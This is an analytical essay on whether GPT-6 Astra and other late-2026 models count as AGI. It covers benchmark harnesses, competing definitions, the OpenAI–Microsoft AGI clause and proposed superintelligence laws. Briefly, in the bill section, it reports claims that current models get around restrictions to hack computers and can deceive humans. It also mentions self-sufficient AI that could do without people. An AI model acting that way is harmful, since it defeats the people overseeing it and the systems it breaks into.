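OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Asked by a reporter whether this was an official announcement, he said that nothing in the company's agreement with Microsoft depended on the term any longer, and he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a bolder guess he made elsewhere, that people will one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

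Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. Huang had said much the same on a podcast in March, but according to R&D World, he then meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post didn't mention the billion-dollar benchmark. An analyst she interviewed said that Astra building such a company is hypothetical until someone sees it happen.

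The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, replied that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Neither claim can therefore be checked as it stands. But there is plenty of evidence about Astra, and other people's definitions can serve as the standard.

### Unfamiliar games

Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that players have to work out without instructions. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

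The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which decides among other things what the model keeps from one request to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at several levels of reasoning effort:

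| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large jump for one new model.

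ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and that harness is better for comparing companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because it lets Astra remember what it was just thinking without having to write it down, as every human player could. Any developer can use the adapter. But the system that scored 99.9% is Astra with the adapter, and anyone who quotes the score should say so.

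The data on human performance is unusually good. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, which makes it a somewhat higher standard than the typical participant's performance. Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person.

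Even so, ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after a machine met it. Its reasons are also sensible. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder, sees invention as the main remaining gap. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on invention. That could still be a human-level test, because ordinary people invent small things all the time, such as a way to keep a door from slamming, but it would stop being one if it required inventions worthy of a scientist.

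Other systems soon joined Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the adapter run, so the newer scores may come from similar set-ups. Other models from the same autumn did badly, with xAI's Grok 4.7 at about 10% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%. A claim that "AI can now" do these tasks is therefore true of a few systems from three companies, but may be false of the model on a reader's phone.

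### Research problems and office work

Astra also scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored much lower on two tests of practical work by AI agents, with 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

These figures are shares of tasks completed, not ranks among people. A typical adult would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so Astra is superhuman there by any ordinary comparison. Without a human score on the same AutomationBench tasks, we can't tell whether 41.4% is better or worse than an average office worker would score. The contrast is still informative, because a person would find the mathematics far harder.

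People often suspect that models with such scores have seen similar questions before. To rule that out, the test described in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. Astra could search the literature and write programs but got no hints. It answered 98% correctly, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem.

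Astra is less impressive when it has to work for a long time without failing. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that it can work independently for about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. If mistakes came at a constant rate per hour of work, the 80% figure would be nearly four hours, since 0.5^(3.9/12) is about 0.8. The steeper drop suggests that Astra fails at some fairly short jobs for reasons mostly unrelated to their length. Human experts also fail at some 12-hour jobs, so the 50% figure on its own doesn't put Astra below human level, but a 20% failure rate on jobs of about an hour would be harder to accept from an employee.

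AI systems can also have trouble with ordinary errands. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to sit with it for three hours. 虎嗅网 also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and many human shopkeepers also lose money at first. But the AI also approved staff leave without thinking and fell behind on the rent, which few human shopkeepers forget to pay.

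### One system or ten thousand?

Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof establishes that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The AGI Society points out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only formalised and verified it, although people took the result as further evidence about Astra.

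The proof was also the work of many agents. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of them had found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or roughly what 440 full-time employees work in a year. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they are not single intellects, and the same reasoning applies here. If a definition compares a machine with a person, the comparison should start with what one copy can do in a reasonable time. The achievement of 10,000 copies is better compared with that of a large research institute.

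No single system has produced the Navier–Stokes proof, Astra's game scores and a rival model's best coding results. Listing them together describes a composite machine that makes AGI look closer than it is, much as the composite human makes it look further away.

### The argument that AGI already exists

The comment in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues reached its conclusion in February, seven months before Astra. It sorts the evidence for general intelligence into three levels:

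- **Turing-test level:** holding a conversation, passing school exams and doing simple reasoning.
- **Expert level:** winning gold medals at international competitions, solving doctoral exam problems in several fields, writing complex code, speaking dozens of languages and helping with research.
- **Superhuman level:** making revolutionary discoveries and consistently outdoing leading experts across many fields.

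Chen and colleagues hold that the language models of early 2026 met the first two levels of evidence. They don't require the third, because people don't meet it either, and conclude that AGI already exists. They add that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for these models.

The autumn results considerably strengthen the evidence for the expert level and begin to provide evidence for the superhuman one. But the argument has a weakness that higher scores can't fix. Among people, anyone who reaches the expert level can be trusted to meet the lower ones. A person who can solve research problems in physics, for example, can also learn a new job. This doesn't follow for AI systems, so even the strongest evidence of expertise leaves open whether a system can do the easier things that exams don't test.

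### Benchmarks, judgement and mechanism

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus address this sort of problem in their reply to Chen and colleagues. In the longer version, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that benchmarks strip away the context in which people use their abilities, and that companies train their systems to do well on them. They cite a study of medical benchmarks in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed information they should have needed, which makes their correct answers weak evidence of medical skill. The models' answers also became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

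To support their point that the same output can come from different processes, they describe an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. Language models often gave the same final ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even where the material contained signs of the uncertainty.

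This is a defect, and perhaps a serious one in work that depends on knowing when to stop. It is less convincing as an argument against behavioural tests, because confidence under uncertainty is itself behaviour. The researchers found the difference by giving people and models the same cases and examining their behaviour more closely. The experiment supports better tests that include ambiguous cases and reward admitting doubt.

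Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, makes a stronger objection. Chen and colleagues treat a person and a language model as black boxes and compare their outputs. Vannacci argues that only the person is a black box. We don't fully understand how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, so we have no rival explanation for it. But we know that language models work by statistically optimising the prediction of words, and that mechanism is enough to explain what they do without appealing to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

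But knowing that a model predicts words does not explain how it solves an unpublished physics problem, just as knowing that neurons fire does not explain how a physicist solves it. Models that get the answer wrong also predict words. No machine could meet Vannacci's condition, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. And if neuroscientists worked out exactly how the brain produces thought, the same condition would imply that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any system could qualify.

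A milder version of the objection still holds, because training on similar questions is a good reason to give a score less weight. The unpublished physics problems and the games without instructions therefore count for more than another exam would.

### Which evidence is out of date?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote in the first half of 2026, and several of their points about what models couldn't do have aged quickly.

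They played down the mathematical proofs of the time, which solved isolated problems from the list left by Paul Erdős. Some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them, and the models mostly searched and recombined known techniques. Navier–Stokes was a well-known problem, so the first objection does not apply to it. The charge of recombination is harder to dismiss, partly because of a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute affects how much of the originality belongs to the machine. Human mathematicians recombine known techniques too, so anyone making this objection would need to say how much novelty a person has to show before we call them intelligent.

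The claim that models are brittle in unfamiliar settings was well supported in the spring, when the leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but it now needs at least a large exception. The evidence on long projects is mixed. Working independently for 12 hours is a great advance, but the drop to 70 minutes is a good reason for caution.

Their economic evidence was never very strong. They cite studies of how much of a typical job AI could do, but these date from 2023, before the current generation of models. They also cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so even a very capable machine can have only a small effect on productivity.

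Other objections still stand. Models depend on people to choose the task, check the result and correct it, as Halperin's evening with the playlists illustrates. The experiment on news sources used older models, so someone would have to repeat it on current ones.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gave a more practical list of weaknesses in early 2026. Almost any adult was then better than the best models at projects lasting more than a couple of days, simple web navigation, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Models also couldn't beat children at Pokémon. Astra's scores on games and computer use show that it has overcome some of these weaknesses, but lasting learning is still a problem. 虎嗅网 notes that Astra invents clever notation for each ARC game but doesn't carry it over to other tasks.

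Some of the newer objections rely on a standard above human level. In Musser's article, the AI researcher Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and learn and reason much better, despite having read far less. That describes a superhuman learner. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel trained as a mathematician and has worked on AI for decades, so a machine that could do whatever he can would be well past the typical person. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, does concern something ordinary people have to some degree.

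### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance but not proof of AGI. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years, and said the key question was how robust this ability was. He also asked whether Astra could make progress on the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

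Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage describe four tasks as ones we might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as reaching the limits of the most proficient people. Going through the list with a typical adult in mind gives a slightly harsher result:

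| Task | Could a typical adult do it? |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately | Yes |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and plot | Yes, if they read novels |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | No, this is a professional journalist's work |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Many could, especially people who play games |
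| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | No, it takes a lawyer |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug | No, and very few programmers could |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | No, only an exceptional writer |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No, only an exceptional screenwriter |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | No, only an exceptional scientist |
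| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | No, it takes a specialist |

A typical adult would manage about three of the tasks. The obituary task probably began as an ordinary one, but an amendment "for clarification" added the comparison with the *New York Times* and made it a professional one. Marcus and Brundage made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, limiting it to proofs that rest on results already in the computer libraries. But success would still require 20 correct conversions out of 20, with papers from different areas of mathematics, and few specialists work across that many areas.

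The pass mark is eight tasks, so even someone who could do all four ordinary tasks and both expert ones would still need two of the tasks at the limits of human ability. The novelist Larry McMurtry won both a Pulitzer Prize and an Oscar, but he was not also a lawyer and a programmer, as the expert tasks would require.

Forrester, a consultancy, is therefore right to say in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to these tasks, and calls moving AGI towards superintelligence the biggest mistake in the field. The dates don't support the accusation against Marcus, because the bet was twenty months old when Astra appeared. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that doing eight of the ten tasks would be *strong evidence* of generality, so a system that can't do eight could still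 be an AGI.

Others have turned the evidence into a requirement. Roytburg's article in *Fortune* quotes the definition that refers to a "well-educated adult", then presents the ten tasks as a way to make it concrete, so that a well-educated adult "can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay". Many readers would meet the original definition, but nearly every well-educated adult would fail this version of it. Halperin is correct when he says in the article that by this standard we have "absolutely" not achieved AGI.

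The main difficulty in assessing the machines is that nobody has asked the judges to rule on them. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which is promising for the last task but is one proof rather than twenty. The ARC games are relevant to the video-game task, although they are abstract, turn-based puzzles. An AI will quite possibly convince the judges on proofs before it convinces them that it knows when to laugh.

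### Verdicts

Forrester says that "competent AGI" has arrived. Its criteria, published in August 2025, require tool-building, self-learning and collaboration. Astra writes its own tools, learns within a single session and can clarify what a user wants, though not reliably. Forrester deserves credit for writing its standard down first, but the standard is very low. A competent AGI has to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which sounds a lot like narrow AI. This definition avoids excluding most people, but only by admitting systems with little generality.

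The strictest recent definition comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. Their AGI must surpass the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The table sets these two definitions beside the earlier ones and gives a verdict on whether the best systems of December 2026 meet each one.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
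| --- | --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Met | Models handle a wide range of topics and tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Met, in their view | Breadth, plus expert-level results in many fields |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Met | Needs only one domain, with supervision |
| Huang's definition of March 2026 | Untested | No AI agent is known to have built a billion-dollar company |
| Genewein and colleagues | Untested, quite possibly met | The median person on most tasks is a modest standard |
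| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Untested | No ranking against skilled adults across most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Untested, probably not met | No official score since GPT-5; long-term memory is doubtful |
| ARC Prize | Untested outside games | Asks for any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not met | Models don't retain what they learn on a job as people do |
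| OpenAI's charter | Not met | Much paid work still needs human supervision |
| LEAP | Not met | Requires better than expert work in nearly every office job |
| Legg's full AGI and Hassabis's AGI | Not met | No single system covers the whole range of human thought |

The best models fail LEAP's standard because it is far above any individual's ability, but they fail Legg's minimal standard because they lack a new employee's ability to get better at the job over the next month. The table doesn't show this difference, and only the second failure is a reason to say that they haven't reached human level. People of ordinary talent also have the other abilities in doubt, such as working reliably for a whole day and recognizing when evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. If a definition requires these abilities, the systems of 2026 are not yet AGI, regardless of their results in mathematics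 and physics. The claim that AGI has arrived is reasonable under a definition that requires median ability at most tasks and tolerates gaps, and it was probably reasonable before Astra.

People could keep debating whether a system has reached AGI while machines passed one threshold after another, because they have a dozen thresholds in mind, some far above others. 虎嗅网 says the debate would have stopped if a system had really crossed the threshold, but this assumes that everyone uses the same one.

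### How soon for the rest?

Legg and Hassabis have both become more confident. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Hassabis shortened his forecast during the year, from a very good chance within five years in April to three to five years in June and two to three in October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

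These forecasts look similar but probably describe different levels of AGI. Hassabis requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which, judging by his Einstein test, is close to Legg's full AGI. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, whereas Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026 ends in 2029. Hassabis may therefore be the more optimistic of the two, even though his standard sounds higher.

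LEAP's median forecast for its own AGI is 2050. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before Astra, and its members may have changed their forecasts since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, and that AI researchers had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. This is a reason to lean towards the earlier dates, but a good record over 18 months is weak evidence for or against a forecast of 2050. Lee also describes a prediction with no definition, the "AGI 2027" of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, and asks how anyone will be able to judge whether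 it was right. Asking LEAP's panel about minimal AGI as well would show how much of the twenty-year gap between its forecast and Hassabis's comes from different expectations about AI progress rather than different definitions of AGI.

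## What depends on the label, and would other terms serve better?

For nearly seven years, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. The companies have since dropped that condition. Two lawmakers in Washington now want to ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The White House, however, uses "superintelligence" to mean every kind of AI.

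### The AGI clause

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the AGI clause through the companies' public statements. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing but did not want to become a product company. Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end when OpenAI achieved AGI.

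The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't specify which humans AGI has to outperform or how to measure "most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in how soon AGI was declared, because the declaration would free OpenAI from sharing the technology that Microsoft was selling.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors.

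An accountant could apply this test more easily than the charter's, but it measures profit rather than intelligence. It doesn't compare the machine with people, it covers anything that sells, and it adds up all the profits, so one very successful product could make up for failure at everything else. Apple has made about $100 billion in a single year from products that nobody considers generally intelligent. But a machine that could do any office job might never earn that much if rivals sold equally good machines cheaply. The figure was also based on what OpenAI owed its investors. That is reasonable in a contract meant to ensure that investors get paid, but a different deal would have changed the definition of AGI without any change in the machines.

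In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until then. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which would gain most from an early declaration. But experts disagree about AGI as much as anyone. In February 2026, a panel of Chen and colleagues could have approved a declaration that a panel of Marcus and his co-authors would have rejected.

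The companies announced that same month that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they dropped both. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, it has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Greg Brockman said in September that nothing in the agreement depended on the term any longer, which fits this reading.

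So the companies replaced a threshold with dates, such as 2032, that don't require a panel of experts to confirm. The change also made it much less legally risky to talk about AGI. If Brockman had welcomed people to "the AGI era" in November 2025, lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was making a declaration under the contract.

### Superintelligence in law

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law against superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance over "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The definition also includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

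Bostrom's superintelligence *greatly* exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. The first part of Sanders and Casar's definition requires only matching human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which is closer to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. It may even be weaker, since a broad range need not include most tasks. Under this part of the definition, anyone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that the models of early 2026 had human-level intelligence could conclude that superintelligence already existed when Sanders and Casar proposed to ban it.

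The wording had apparently changed by the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) both describe a system that "exceeds" human cognition. That raises the threshold above human level, but possibly by very little, and it doesn't specify which humans the system should be compared with. In a trial, the prosecution would want to compare it with a typical adult and the defence with the best person at each task, so whether someone went to prison would depend on the argument about "anything a human can do".

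The best-known criticism of the bill on this point, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects to a different part of it, the "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now.

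This reading of the text seems right. The ban applies if a machine has any one of the listed traits, whereas a definition of AGI is hardest to meet when it requires every ability on its list. According to Roll Call, the ban's list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, which nearly every adult has.

However, the sponsors can call something a precursor without claiming that it is superintelligent, just as a law against enriching uranium doesn't treat the uranium as a bomb. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with stopping the most capable ones. The main problem is the bill's name. Most people who support "a ban on superintelligence" probably picture a machine far beyond any human, and may not realise that the ban would also cover models people use at work. The bill is not law, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled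 Congress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes another attempt at a legal definition, a 2025 Senate bill whose definition of artificial superintelligence includes operating autonomously for long periods.

President Trump lowered the threshold much further. In his executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), he told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) quotes the order's definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It adopts the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes spam filters and Deep Blue, which decided on chess moves.

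The order justifies the new name on the grounds that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate aspects of human intelligence. Even if that were a good reason to call those systems superintelligent, the definition also applies the name to non-frontier systems. Trump has given a simpler reason, that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

The order has had little legal effect so far. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, notes that it left existing legal definitions unchanged. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. Usage is mixed. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an initiative on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative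 Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for large language models that had reached or nearly reached "the high bar of super intelligence".

The bill and the order wouldn't contradict each other in court, because each defines its own term. They are harder for the public to reconcile, because the White House has announced a competition for children to explore super intelligence while Sanders wants to imprison people who build it.

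### Thresholds that are too high or too low

A mistaken threshold does harm only if someone acts on it, and how much harm depends on the action. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is as capable as a person, and a government is deciding whether to prepare for the consequences. Preparing too early would waste 1 unit of money, and preparing too late would cost 9. The government should prepare now, because the chance is above 10%, the point at which the expected cost of waiting (0.1 × 9) equals the expected waste from preparing (0.9 × 1).

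A hospital is meanwhile deciding whether to let the same system work without supervision. Wrongly trusting it would be nine times as bad as wrongly supervising it, so the hospital should wait until the chance that it can be trusted is above 90%. Both decisions are correct on the same evidence. But if both institutions wait for someone to announce that the system "is AGI", one of them will probably decide wrongly.

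A high threshold is dangerous for a government. If it defines AGI as expert performance in nearly every job, machines could replace half the country's office workers while officials truthfully said that AGI had not arrived. AI Impacts foresaw this problem in 2014. The danger is smaller if officials watch for particular abilities, which people can notice without a definition of AGI. For example, a bank can notice that software has become good at breaking into banks' computer systems.

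A low threshold is worse for the hospital, because the label would then overstate how reliable a system is. "Human-level" suggests that a system needs about as much checking as a person. If the owner of the San Francisco shop had supervised its AI shopkeeper only as closely as they would an experienced manager, they might not have noticed the unpaid rent in time.

A low threshold can also harm the government eventually. It prompts early preparation, but if AGI is declared and daily life doesn't change, people may conclude that the warnings about it were wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and most people's jobs did not immediately change. That conclusion would be a mistake, because most of the warnings concerned much more capable machines, but it is easy to make when both kinds of machine have the same name. The word "superintelligence" could cause a similar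 problem, since a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds silly if the term covers spam filters.

Researchers could use a survey to test how many people reason this way. They could tell one group that AGI has already arrived under a weak definition, tell another that it has not, and ask both how worried they are about more advanced AI. Until someone does this, the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

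### Toner's case against "AGI"

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks people should stop using the term AGI. She compares it to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. When AI could only recognise postcodes or detect credit card fraud, the whole cloud lay in roughly one direction, so the term was useful. Today's best systems are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so "towards AGI" no longer describes a clear direction.

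This is close to Irving's comparison with a drive to the Bay Area, but Toner also explains why the definitions diverged. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met all of them at about the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, it could meet one definition long before the next.

Toner thinks the word had stopped being useful by 2022, when the first version of ChatGPT was clearly general but not human-level in most ways. People kept "AGI" and coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for the systems they already had, a term that, she notes with some irony, was supposed to mean something quite different from AGI. She imagines three people who could discuss AGI for an hour before noticing that they mean different things by it. One means OpenAI's o3 model with some tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without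 humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain and is conscious.

Toner's argument is persuasive about the term "AGI" on its own. It is weaker against a named definition, such as Legg's minimal AGI, because people who use that term can look up what it requires. Any remaining disagreement would be about whether a system meets those requirements.

According to Toner, people mostly use "AGI" for one of two purposes. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go. For this, she suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence", which she also considers fuzzy but still distant enough to serve this purpose. "Superintelligence" only works here if people keep using it for something distant, and the White House now applies it to software from the 1990s. A commenter on her post doubted that this usage would last, having already seen misleading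 definitions of superintelligence. The commenter also thinks that some people deliberately distort definitions to claim a famous achievement, in which case no choice of word will stop them.

Other people say "AGI" because they expect the world to change abruptly at some point. Toner asks them to specify what will trigger the change, and suggests four possibilities:

- fully automated AI research, because it might set off an intelligence explosion
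- AI that adapts as well as people do, because huge numbers of jobs might disappear for good
- self-sufficient AI, which would not need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

No ability shows whether a machine is conscious, and a conscious machine could be bad at everything, so consciousness doesn't belong on a scale with the other terms. Separating it from AGI is a clear improvement, because people who argue about whether a machine is "really" intelligent are sometimes arguing about whether it feels anything.

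Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, worries that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" lose people's attention and mean very different things to different people. Toner therefore also recommends vivid predictions, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. These are hard to misread, and nobody could redefine a word to claim that one had come true. But they describe the results of advanced AI, so they are little help in deciding what to do beforehand.

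### Adaptability in place of generality

Toner's second milestone resembles a proposal by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that AGI is a bad goal because humans, the usual model for it, are not general.

They start with chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best player ever, but ordinary computers beat him easily with software that isn't especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, and we don't notice how much else we are bad at because we rarely try it.

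Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Humans cannot learn most possible rules, but this is a weak reason to call human intelligence narrow, because every possible machine has the same limit. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer to every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs must cover 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Most such rules have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorising about 10^30 separate answers, which no brain or computer could do.

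Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem, because a method that gains on some must lose on others. They conclude that a general machine would be worse at any one task than a specialist with the same resources. As they put it, the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. This is a sensible argument about how to build AI, but the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including patternless ones, so one method can still do well on most of the problems people care about.

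Their replacement for AGI, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, so a system doesn't have to know everything at the start.

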